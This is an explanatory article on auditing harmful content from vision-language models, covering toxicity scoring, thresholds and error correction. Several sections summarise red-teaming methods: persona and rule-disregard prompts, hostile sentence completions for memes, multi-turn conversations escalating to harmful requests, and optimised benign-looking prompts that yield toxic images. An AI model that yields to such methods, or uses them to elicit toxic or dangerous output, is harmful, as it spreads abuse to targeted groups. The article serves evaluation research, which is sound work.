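# Categories of harmful content produced by vision-language models and how they are audited

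## What vision-language models produce and what counts as harmful

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts, answer questions about scanned pages and describe scenes to people who cannot see them. VLMs can also write ridicule of a politician, stereotypes about the people in a photograph, cruel jokes or sexually explicit text. Harmful content is any output that an audit or a policy counts as unacceptable. An audit is a systematic test in which researchers collect a model's outputs, judge them, and report how often harmful content appears and in what form.

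Harm is harder to judge when text accompanies an image than when it stands alone, because the image can change what the words mean. For example, "Right where they belong" is a compliment under a photograph of new graduates but an insult under one of prisoners. Knowing how the model processes the photograph helps clarify what an auditor can learn from such a sentence.

### From image to text

Most VLMs have three parts, which *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares, or patches, and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an item so that similar items lie close together. A small network, the projector, converts these embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the user's prompt as one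 sequence. In the system that Lee and colleagues built, nearly all of the parameters (adjustable numbers) are in the language model. The encoder has about 400 million, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Language models also handle text as tokens, each usually a word or a piece of one, so an image takes up about as much of the model's input as a long paragraph.

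The model writes its answer one token at a time. Given the image, the prompt and the words so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives the rule for text alone: the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. With an image v and a prompt q, the rule becomes

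p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | t₁, v, q) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v, q).

This procedure does not check whether a sentence is kind or true. Developers train models further to follow instructions and decline some of them, which makes unwanted replies less likely but still possible. Models usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same meme and prompt can produce a bland caption on one run and an insult on the next. If one reply in twenty is insulting, a batch of ten will contain at least one insult about 40% of the time. Auditors who draw different numbers of replies can therefore report different results for the same model.

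It is also hard to tell how much of a VLM's answer comes from the image. Lee and colleagues tested their system on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions about images, with and without the images. It answered 56.8% of the questions correctly with the images and 42.3% without them, where guessing would give about 12%. The language model could therefore answer many questions from their wording alone. The experiment did not test harmful content, and its language model was trained only on text, whereas most current VLMs are trained on images and text together. Still, an auditor who gets an insulting reply to a meme cannot assume that the meme provoked it. The prompt alone may have been enough, and the auditor would have to run it without the image to find out.

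### Systems that also produce images

Some systems generate images as well as text. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them by how they make the image. Chameleon and Janus represent images as tokens and generate them one after another, as they do words. Transfusion and BAGEL use a single network for text and images but produce the image by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In Qwen-Image, a VLM processes the request and passes its internal representation to a separate diffusion model, which makes the image. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes another group that uses diffusion for text too, filling in masked words and image tokens from a shared vocabulary.

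The form of a model's output matters more to an auditor than its internal design, since a classifier built for text cannot rate a picture. In *ToViLaG*, an early study of harm in both generated text and generated images, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023) scored captions with Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of text. For images, they trained three classifiers, one each for pornographic, violent and bloody pictures. A racist cartoon with no nudity, violence or blood would fall outside all three. Results for "toxic text" and "toxic images" may therefore cover quite different harms, even in the same paper.

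People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the safety checks for the preceding version. A language model screens the request. A monitoring model then examines the text and images that go into the generator, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts written to provoke violations. With one of the two models in the release, 1.09% of the prompts led to an unsafe image that the checks would have let through.

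That low figure has different causes for sexual and political prompts. The checks stopped 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and only 10.4% ended in an acceptable picture. The checks stopped 9.2% of the political prompts, and 90.4% ended in an acceptable picture. Unacceptable pictures reached the user for 0.52% of the sexual prompts and 0.35% of the political ones. An outsider who could count only the images that reached the user would find the two categories almost equally safe and would not learn that safety on sexual prompts depends almost entirely on the filter. OpenAI used deliberately hostile prompts and automatic labels, so none of these percentages is an estimate for ordinary use.

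### Harm in the input, in the output and in the use

A hateful meme is an image with text that attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sex, often as a joke. When somebody shows one to a model, the harm is in the input. A content moderator might do this for good reason, and a reply that explains whom the meme insults, and how, is useful. If the model instead adds its own insult, the output is harmful too.

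How often harmful images lead to harmful captions depends on the model. Wang and colleagues gave 21,559 pornographic, violent or bloody images to a range of captioning models and generated ten captions for each image. CLIP-ViL produced at least one toxic caption for 0.74% of the images, while a version of BLIP2 did so for 40.41% of the same images. These models are old, so the rates are no guide to current ones. Wang and colleagues also showed that innocuous-looking input can lead to harmful output. Using an automatic search that swapped a few words at a time, they constructed 902 innocuous-looking prompts that tend to make image generators produce toxic images.

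Sometimes an input is harmful only because of how its text and image combine. *MDIT-Bench* (Jin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether the people in a picture are better suited to picking cotton. The question names no group and the photograph can be ordinary, but the combination is racist when the photograph shows Black people. *ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in social media posts and in prompts that lead VLMs into toxic dialogue. A check that looks at the text and the image separately would pass both.

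People can also use harmless output to cause harm. A VLM can accurately describe a photograph of a house, including the street sign and the car in the drive, and a stalker can use the description to find whoever lives there. An image system can produce a picture of a politician shaking hands with a businessman, and somebody can post it as proof of a meeting that never took place. An audit that scores outputs will not find such cases, because the same output could be used harmlessly. OpenAI's measures against deception with generated images include metadata and an invisible watermark, which can show that a picture was generated even after it has left the system. OpenAI's policy also forbids certain realistic fakes of real people and treats the picture itself as the violation, so the distinction between harmful output and harmful use depends partly on the policy.

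### Toxic and harmful

An output is toxic when a named scorer rates its wording as rude, insulting, threatening, profane or hateful at or above a chosen threshold. The scorer has usually been Perspective API, made by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 223 papers that used the service, 61 of them to evaluate language models. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make people leave a discussion. The service scores toxicity from 0 to 1, and researchers choose the threshold, often 0.5. Perspective API's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

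Content counts as harmful when it violates a policy or meets an audit's own criteria for harm. It doesn't have to be rude, so a calm, well-written text that encourages self-harm can count even though it insults nobody. OpenAI's categories for images include self-harm, extremism and political content, and a catch-all group covers religious satire and compromising depictions of real people.

Neither of the categories "toxic" and "harmful" contains the other. If a museum caption quotes a slur from an old poster in order to condemn it, a scorer that receives only the text may rate the caption toxic because of the slur, though hardly any policy would call it harmful. Hartmann and colleagues collect similar findings. Perspective API has labelled replies that argue against hate as hateful, and Jigsaw's own early tests rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. They attribute these errors partly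 to the design, which gives a text the same score regardless of speaker, audience or setting.

A stereotype can be harmful even when it is polite. "People like her make such devoted cleaners" contains no rude word and might even pass for praise. This is implicit toxicity, harm carried by meaning, and a scorer that responds mainly to vocabulary will tend to rate it low. Jin and colleagues point out that such toxicity can be positive in tone, and they separate cases that a reader can detect from the text or the image alone from those that emerge only when the two are combined. Some models also have trouble with the combined kind. In a multiple-choice test from the same study, LLaVA-NeXT, an open VLM, chose the acceptable answer in 92% of the questions without such a hidden combination and 33% of those with one, where guessing gives 20%. A small Qwen2-VL model did slightly better on the questions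 with a hidden combination (67% against 63%).

Evidence that readers react uniformly to toxic content is weak, so basing toxicity on their reactions rather than on somebody's rules does not clearly make it the more objective of the two measures. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that ties toxicity to people leaving. They also note that the annotators who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, whereas the published definition also requires that the comment be likely to make people leave. Toxicity scores are cheap and fast to produce, which largely explains why auditors use them on thousands of outputs.

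Policies are hard to apply to borderline content. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLSU* that safety tests often group such content with clearly unsafe content. Models and filters then either overblock, refusing or blocking material that the policy allows, or let through plainly harmful material.

### The five steps of an audit

An audit that leads to a content filter, a component that blocks or flags material by category, has five steps. The auditors choose inputs, collect the model's outputs, score them, group the flagged ones into themes, and turn the themes into rules for the filter. The central example is *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Erol, Padhi and colleagues, 2025), which examines how prone large VLMs are to toxic responses, a weakness that malicious actors could exploit to spread such content more or less automatically. The journal version, *Unmasking Toxicity and Vulnerabilities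 in Large Vision-Language Models*, tests both downloadable and closed models, including LLaVA, Qwen, Gemini, GPT and Grok, with prompts that imitate real-world social manipulation.

In an invented example, a vision-language model receives a meme and a prompt asking for a funny caption. The meme shows a mayor cutting a ribbon in front of a bridge that stops halfway across the river, with the words "Delivered as promised" below it. The model responds, "Only a clown throws a party for half a bridge."

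A scorer gives this caption a toxicity score of 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, it counts as toxic and is flagged. An algorithm then groups the flagged outputs by the similarity of their embeddings into topics, and places this caption in a topic with others about broken promises, ministers and fools. The auditors read a sample from the topic, merge it with a neighbouring topic about election campaigns, and name the resulting broader group, called a theme, "ridicule of politicians".

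Suppose that on a second run the model had written, "With three children at home, she was never going to finish a bridge." The tone is mild, so the caption scores 0.07 and is left out of the set that an algorithm groups and auditors read. The list of themes will then include stereotypes about mothers only if a ruder output contains one.

If the filter in the last step reuses the score and blocks every caption at 0.5 or above, it removes the clown caption and passes the remark about the children. A city newspaper that allows mockery of officials' work but forbids stereotypes about mothers would want the opposite result for both captions.

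## What the models are shown and asked, and how often they answer with toxic content

The model wrote the caption about the clown and the half-built bridge in reply to a political meme and a request for a joke. If an engineer had uploaded a photograph of the same bridge and asked for its span, the model would probably have given a number. The inputs therefore limit what an audit can find. Auditors who use only holiday photographs will see few insults. If they never show the model a politician, they will see no ridicule of politicians, even if the model would readily write it.

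A model can look safer than it is when a test contains little for it to refuse. *ELITE*, a 2025 safety benchmark for VLMs, was a response to earlier test sets that contained ambiguous items, little harmful material and few kinds of image-text combination. At the other extreme, Erol and colleagues chose inputs that were likely to provoke toxic replies.

### Memes, unfinished sentences and jokes

Erol and colleagues used 3,756 hateful memes and 3,552 memes about US politics. Because nearly half of the images were political, a large theme of political ridicule in the outputs would partly reflect the choice of memes.

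The models received four kinds of prompts about the memes. In one, the model received a meme with the beginning of a toxic sentence and had to complete the sentence. In another, it had to explain the joke. Some prompts gave the model a persona or told it to disregard its rules. These methods require no further training and little computing power, so an ordinary user could do the same.

An unfinished sentence has to suit its meme, or the task makes little sense. Erol and colleagues matched the two by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If m is the embedding of the meme and s that of the sentence, then

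cos(m, s) = (m · s) / (‖m‖ ‖s‖) = Σ mᵢsᵢ / (√Σ mᵢ² × √Σ sᵢ²).

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lists' lengths as vectors, so that only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. If embeddings had only two numbers and a meme's embedding were (3, 4), a sentence at (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. It would be a better match than a sentence at (4, −3), which would have a similarity of (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

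When the meme and the text match well, a hostile ending fits both. But the text is already hostile, and a model that picks probable continuations will tend to keep the same tone. A toxic completion may therefore have little to do with the meme.

### How often the open models gave toxic replies

The first version of the audit tested five open models, which anyone can download, from the LLaVA, InstructBLIP, Fuyu and Qwen families. The models gave toxic replies most often when asked to complete a toxic sentence, with rates ranging from 8.7% to 21.5%, the highest from Qwen-VL-Chat. When asked to explain a joke, they gave toxic replies 6.6% to 11.1% of the time. The other two types of prompt mostly produced lower rates.

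Some of the flagged explanations may have been good answers, since an accurate explanation of a meme that compares people to animals has to mention the comparison. Toxic sentence completions are harder to excuse this way, because the model writes the ending itself.

The headline figure of the first version is a mean toxicity rate of 16.13%, which is close to the average for sentence completion alone. The scorer flagged 3,287 of all 38,128 replies, or 8.6%, so the headline figure is almost twice the rate for the whole audit. If the four ways of asking had each produced the same number of replies, and completion had averaged about 16%, the other three would have averaged about 6%.

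Even the overall rate of 8.6% depends on the mix of questions. With the same models, it would have been higher if more of the replies had been sentence completions and lower if more had been answers to the milder questions. The 38,128 replies are about a quarter of the 146,160 there would have been if all five models had been asked about each of the 7,308 memes in all four ways and had answered once each time.

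Erol and colleagues also calculated effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is. A significance test shows whether chance alone could easily have produced the difference. With tens of thousands of replies, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the effect size is more useful here. The way of asking had a larger effect on how often the five models gave toxic replies than the choice of model did.

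The two effects still overlap. The least affected model gave toxic endings to 8.7% of the unfinished sentences, while another model gave toxic answers 11.1% of the time when only asked to explain jokes. Ranking models therefore requires asking them all the same questions.

### Closed models and their successors

In the journal version, Erol and colleagues added closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had the highest rate of toxic replies at 46.93%, followed by LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B at 23.81% and xAI's Grok-2-Vision-1212 at 17.98%. The mean rose to 19.32%, which is above Grok's rate even though Grok's was the third highest. This can happen when one model's rate is far above the others.

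The scorer also rates insults separately. It rated 47.94% of Gemini's replies as insulting, slightly more than it rated as toxic, whereas the insult rates of LLaVA (14.62%) and Grok (12.27%) were well below their toxicity rates. Swearing or sexual language alone therefore cannot explain Gemini's toxicity rate. Gemini may produce these replies because it follows instructions well, including instructions to finish a nasty sentence, but the rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

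Merging the two versions into one ranking would be a mistake. The most affected model in the first version reached 21.5%. That rate would rank third in the journal version, ahead of Grok, but the journal version does not list the model in that position. Either the set of models changed or the same model got a different rate under a changed procedure.

Google and xAI have since replaced both of these closed models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers some of their successors, including Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. It combines standard benchmarks with adversarial tests, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best on the standard image-and-text benchmarks, with 92.14% safe responses, and that Grok 4.1 Fast and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 were far behind.

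Memes remained difficult for these newer models. Scores fell as low as 44% on memes whose harm is implicit and depends on cultural knowledge, although the models did well on SIUO, a benchmark in which the image and the text are each harmless but call for caution in combination. The testers also describe a model analysing a picture in a neutral, academic tone and supplying dangerous details that somebody could act on. An audit based on toxicity scores would probably miss this failure because it has little to do with rudeness.

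Developers also test their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses forbidden requests combining text and images, and measures the share of responses that a grader classifies as safe. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, the category closest to the memes in the audit by Erol and colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant.

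The two kinds of test also differ in what they ask for. OpenAI uses requests that its policy forbids, so the model should decline or give a safe answer instead. Asking a model to explain the joke in a meme is often legitimate, and a good model should explain it without adding insults of its own. A model could refuse every forbidden request and still write cruel captions when asked for funny ones.

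### Inputs that single out one model

OpenAI's system card also reports results on inputs selected because earlier models had failed on them. Attacker models wrote a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse) specifically to defeat past GPT models. The older models refused these prompts less often than GPT-6 Astra did, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts targeted models of that generation. Part of the newer model's lead may therefore come from how the prompts were selected. To reduce a related problem, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data.

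The 902 innocuous-looking prompts in *ToViLaG* are an extreme case. Wang and colleagues started from 10,000 harmless captions and searched automatically for altered versions that made one image generator, Stable Diffusion, produce toxic images. They then generated ten images per prompt with each of six generators. Because the prompts were selected this way, Stable Diffusion inevitably produced at least one toxic image for every prompt.

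CogView2 had the lowest rate of the six generators when the prompts were openly toxic, with 8.10% of them leading to at least one toxic image. With innocuous prompts, its rate was 44.68%, the second highest. CLIP-GEN had the second-highest rate with toxic prompts, 22.93%, and the lowest with innocuous ones, 7.32%. An auditor who used only one set of prompts would therefore have recommended a generator with the second-highest rate on the other set.

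"Innocuous" here means that a prompt's wording scored below 0.5 for toxicity. A program had optimised the prompts to cause harm, so, like hateful memes, they aren't typical of everyday requests. They do show that filtering prompts for bad words will not be enough.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a measure, WInToRe, that takes the toxicity of the input into account. For a threshold τ, it subtracts the share of outputs that score above τ from the share of inputs that do so, and then averages the result over M thresholds:

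WInToRe = (1/M) Σₘ [share of inputs above τₘ − share of outputs above τₘ].

WInToRe ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the outputs are more toxic than the inputs. With the innocuous prompts, five of the six generators had negative values, down to −0.19 for Stable Diffusion, while CLIP-GEN had 0.01. Comparing outputs with inputs is also useful in meme audits, because it can distinguish a model that adds hostility from one that receives a lot of it. However, very toxic inputs raise the value, so it is comparable only between models that received the same inputs. Even BLIP2, the worst captioning model in the same study, had a value of 0.65.

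The captioning test, in which CLIP-ViL and BLIP2 were so far apart, met this condition. Five models fell between those two, producing at least one toxic caption for 2.06% of images (VinVL), 3.41% (OFA), 11.57% (GIT), 29.25% (LLaVA) and 32.51% (BLIP). CLIP-ViL, VinVL and OFA had the three lowest rates. Their developers had used small, clean training datasets, while most of the other models had learned from larger and messier collections from the web. The finding that the question matters more than the model may therefore hold only for models as similar as the five in the first version by Erol and colleagues.

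These percentages are shares of images, whereas Erol and colleagues count replies. If LLaVA wrote one toxic caption in ten for each affected image, its 29.25% of images would correspond to only 2.9% of captions. More than half of the 21,559 images came from a collection of protest photographs and served as the violent category, though a protest can be peaceful.

### Conversations of several turns

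Everything so far concerns single requests, but people often approach a subject gradually in conversation. *REVEAL* (Jindal and Deshpande, 2025) tested whether this makes harmful replies more likely. It starts with a written policy on sexual content, violence or misinformation. OpenAI's GPT-4o turns each part of the policy into search queries, a search engine finds a real image for each query, and GPT-4o writes a harmful question about the image. GPT-4o then expands the question into five to seven user messages that begin harmlessly, introduce the image and end with an openly harmful request. In one example, a chat about post-apocalyptic films led to a comic-book fight scene and then to a request for real ways to disable an opponent.

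Five models each received the same set of about 950 conversations, and GPT-4o judged the results. A conversation counted as harmful if at least one reply violated the policy. For comparison, the models also received the original questions on their own.

| Model | Harmful, one turn | Harmful, several turns | Refused, one turn | Refused, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.80% | 6.33% | 3.88% | 0.92% |
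| Pixtral | 10.11% | 10.62% | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| Llama 3.2 | 6.95% | 16.55% | 12.97% | 1.74% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.06% | 10.32% | 22.78% | 19.1% |
| Phi-3.5V | 3.98% | 13.18% | 56.79% | 6.44% |
| Overall | 5.78% | 11.40% | 19.47% | 5.82% |

The overall rate of harmful replies was roughly twice as high in conversations as for single questions, and the models ranked differently. Qwen2-VL had the lowest rate for single questions, and GPT-4o had the lowest for conversations. Phi-3.5V had a low rate for single questions, where it refused more than half the time. In conversations it refused far less often and produced harmful replies three times as often. Pixtral's results hardly changed between the two.

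The doubling does not prove that a model becomes more likely to give a harmful reply as a conversation goes on, because a conversation offers five to seven chances for one and a single question offers only one chance. However, the early messages were deliberately harmless, so most of those chances were unlikely to produce a harmful reply. Counting only harmful replies to the last message would have given a fairer comparison, but the published rate is the right one for an operator who wants to know how many conversations contain a harmful reply.

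Jindal and Deshpande also ran the conversations with GPT-4o after removing the references to images. The rate of harm was 4.49%, against 6.33% with images. The gap was widest for violence, at 6.60% against 10.89%. The meme audits need this kind of control. The comparison suggests that images add to the harm but that much of it occurs without them. The overall gap amounts to fewer than twenty conversations with one model, so its exact size is uncertain.

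GPT-4o wrote the conversations, judged them and was one of the models tested, which could have worked in its favour. Three in-house safety experts checked the judgments, and agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1) above 0.8. Gross errors in the judging are therefore unlikely, but GPT-4o may still have handled questions in its own style better.

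The same study's combined score, the "Safety-Usability Index", deserves more suspicion. It is the harmonic mean of the harm and refusal rates, and lower is supposed to be better. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so Pixtral gets 1.70%, almost as good as GPT-4o's 1.61%, even though its conversations turned harmful far more often (10.62% against 6.33%). A model that never refused would get a perfect score of zero however much harm it produced.

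*REVEAL* also fixed the user messages in advance, so the simulated user could not react to a refusal. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include attackers that read each answer and change their approach, and the model passes only if it withstands every attack within a set number of attempts. A determined person behaves more like these attackers than like a script, so the rates from *REVEAL* may understate how much toxic content such a person could obtain.

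Its rates are not directly comparable with those of Erol and colleagues either. One of the harmful replies that Jindal and Deshpande print is a calm but false statement that the media altered and improved the "I Have a Dream" speech. A toxicity scorer would be unlikely to flag that. Conversely, even a very insulting joke about a mayor might break none of the three policies.

### From provoked replies to ordinary use

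How often a model produces toxic text in ordinary use depends on what people ask it. If wₖ is the share of requests of kind k, and rₖ is the rate of toxic replies to them, the overall rate is

R = Σ wₖ rₖ.

An audit with provocative inputs estimates rₖ for a few kinds of request. It does not measure wₖ, which requires access to the service's traffic.

An audit that tests only meme requests can't show whether they produce most of a service's toxic replies. Suppose a service receives a million requests with images a day, 200 of which ask the model to finish a hostile sentence about a meme. At a toxicity rate of 16%, those 200 requests produce 32 toxic replies. If one in 20,000 of the other 999,800 requests gets a toxic reply, they produce about 50, more than the meme requests do. If the rate is one in 200,000, they produce about five, and most of the toxic replies come from the meme requests.

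OpenAI similarly warns that its error rates for GPT-6 Astra do not represent average traffic. It built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it ran the model without the finished product's additional safeguards.

The rates from provoked replies are much more informative about deliberate misuse, because a malicious user chooses the requests. Someone who wants insulting captions can use the kind of question that produces them most often and discard replies that are too mild. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by the toxicity rate. For sentence completion, the five open models would require between about five attempts (at 21.5%) and about twelve (at 8.7%). A short program could make these attempts automatically, so even the least affected model would delay such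 a user only slightly.

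## How each output is scored

Auditors with 38,128 replies need software to score them. Erol and colleagues used Perspective API. Wang and colleagues used it for their captions, and *REVAL* (2025), another evaluation of VLMs, also used it. The software determines which replies count as toxic, so its errors affect both the toxicity rate and the themes that auditors later find.

### From a text to a number

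A program sends Perspective API a text and a list of attributes, such as toxicity or insult, and the service returns a number from 0 to 1 for each attribute. The service does not receive the image. In the example from Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a comment gets 0.9 for toxicity. Erol and colleagues used six attributes. The last column of the table gives the share of sentence completions that scored 0.5 or more, as a range from the lowest to the highest of their five open models.

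| Attribute | What it covers | Share at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion | 8.7–21.5% |
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative comments about a person or group | 6.7–13.4% |
| Profanity | Swearing and other obscene language | 3.4–10.4% |
| Identity attack | Hateful comments about people because of their identity | 2.5–6.7% |
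| Threat | An intention to injure somebody or use violence | 0.5–2.1% |
| Severe toxicity | Very hateful or aggressive comments, with much less weight on mild swearing | 0.1–0.5% |

A reply can score high on several attributes at once. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw defines each attribute in one sentence and does not explain how the attributes relate or whether the list is complete.

Perspective API's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub question, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute in the comment. A text that scores 0.9 is therefore more likely to strike readers as toxic than one that scores 0.6, but it is not necessarily worse. "What a stupid idea" might score 0.9 because nearly everyone finds it rude. A polite hint that a family should move away before something happens to them might score only 0.3, although it is far more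 serious. In the audit by Erol and colleagues, Qwen-VL-Chat's sentence completions scored at most 0.961 for toxicity and 0.565 for severe toxicity.

Even as a probability, the number needs care. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. Toxic texts are usually much rarer than that. If a score s were an accurate probability for the balanced dataset, and a share π of the audited outputs were toxic, Bayes' rule would give the probability for an audited output as

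sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

If 5% of outputs are toxic, a score of 0.9 would correspond to only a 32% probability that an output is toxic. The actual probability also depends on how closely a VLM's replies resemble the comments in Jigsaw's dataset.

The service may also miss harmful content late in a long reply. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation does not mention. Erol and colleagues allowed replies of up to 256 tokens, or roughly 1,000 characters of English. One of their prompts told the model to answer first as itself and then as a character without rules, and asked for an aggressive comment last. In a long reply, that comment could fall beyond the limit, which may partly explain the prompt's fairly low toxicity rates. Auditors can avoid the problem by scoring long replies in pieces.

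### What the threshold changes

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues scored the toxicity of about 99,000 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of English web text that researchers use to provoke language models. About 75% of the sentences scored below 0.5, 20% between 0.5 and 0.75, and 5% at 0.75 or above. With a threshold of 0.5, a quarter of the sentences count as toxic. If the scores in the middle group are spread evenly, raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces that share by almost two-thirds, to about 9%.

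The caption about the clown and the half-built bridge scored 0.62, so it would no longer count as toxic at a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the remark about the mother of three, which scored 0.07, would also flag a very large number of ordinary captions.

The threshold can also change which model looks worse. When Erol and colleagues asked the models to explain a joke, 11.1% of Fuyu-8b's replies reached 0.5, compared with 9.3% of Qwen-VL-Chat's. But a quarter of Qwen-VL-Chat's replies scored above 0.361, while a quarter of Fuyu-8b's scored above 0.352. At a threshold of 0.36, Qwen-VL-Chat would have had the slightly higher rate.

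Jigsaw offered guidance on toxicity thresholds, but it had tested them only for particular collections and tasks. A toxicity rate is close to meaningless without the threshold used to calculate it, yet Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose a value such as 0.7 ad hoc and did not always report it.

### From the measured rate to the true rate

Suppose careful human readers would call 500 of 10,000 outputs toxic, a rate of 5%. If the scorer catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 400 toxic outputs and 475 non-toxic ones, or 875 in total. The auditor then reports a toxicity rate of 8.75%, and 54% of the flagged outputs are false alarms because non-toxic outputs are so much more common.

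The share of toxic outputs that the scorer catches is its sensitivity (Se), and the share of non-toxic outputs that it correctly leaves alone is its specificity (Sp). If θ is the true rate, the measured rate is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge other models' answers, but the formula works for any scorer that sorts outputs into two groups.

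*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect scorer overstates low rates and understates high ones. The errors cancel out at a true rate of (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which is 20% in the example. The scorer's errors also make models look more alike than they are. With the invented error rates, the measured 8.7% and 21.5% for sentence completion would correspond to true rates of 4.9% and 22%, so the highest rate would be about 4.5 times the lowest instead of 2.5 times.

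A higher threshold usually produces fewer false alarms but misses more toxic outputs. If raising it to 0.7 reduced the share of toxic outputs caught to 55% and the false alarm rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall to 3.7%, now below the true rate. Only 26% of the flagged outputs would be errors, so people who read them to find themes would waste less time. But they would never see 225 of the 500 toxic outputs, compared with 100 before.

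Error rates also vary with the kind of text, so they need to be measured separately for each kind of prompt. In the audit by Erol and colleagues, the scorer flagged only 0.1% of InstructBLIP's replies to the prompt that told it to disregard its rules. If the scorer had wrongly flagged 5% of the non-toxic replies, that figure would have been much higher. Explanations of racist jokes probably cause more false alarms because they often quote the offensive words.

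A scorer's error rates can also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting several models with one shared set of error rates can create differences between them. Suppose that two VLMs both have a true rate of 5%, but the scorer wrongly flags 5% of one model's non-toxic replies and 7% of the other's. The measured rates are 8.75% and 10.65%. If the auditor corrects both with the first model's error rates, the estimates are 5% and 7.5%, so the gap grows from 1.9 to 2.5 percentage points even though the true rates are equal.

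### Two hundred labelled replies

Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires human labels. Erol and colleagues had three people label 200 randomly chosen replies as toxic or not and as insulting or not, and presented this as a validation of the scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two people each mark 17 of the 200 replies as toxic, and they have 15 of these in common. They agree on 196 replies, or 98%. They would agree on 84.4% by chance, so kappa is 0.87. A third person who marked nothing as toxic would agree with either of them on 91.5% of the replies but would have a kappa of 0.

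The average kappa between annotators was 0.91 for toxicity and 0.82 for insults. Researchers commonly call values above 0.80 "almost perfect" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", according to *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020). On insults, two annotators had a kappa of 0.97 with each other but only 0.75 and 0.74 with the third, so what counts as an insult was evidently less clear than the average suggests.

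The larger problem is that all of these figures measure how well the annotators agreed with each other, not how well Perspective API agreed with them. The three annotators could have agreed on every reply while half of Perspective API's flags were wrong. The 200 labels would have been enough for a first estimate of its agreement with the annotators. Erol and colleagues could have counted how many replies both the annotators and Perspective API labeled toxic, how many neither did, and how many only one of them did.

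Such an estimate would have been rough. At the audit's overall rate of 8.6%, a random sample of 200 contains about 17 replies that the scorer flags, and probably a similar number that people would call toxic. If the scorer caught 14 of 17 toxic replies, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 96%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

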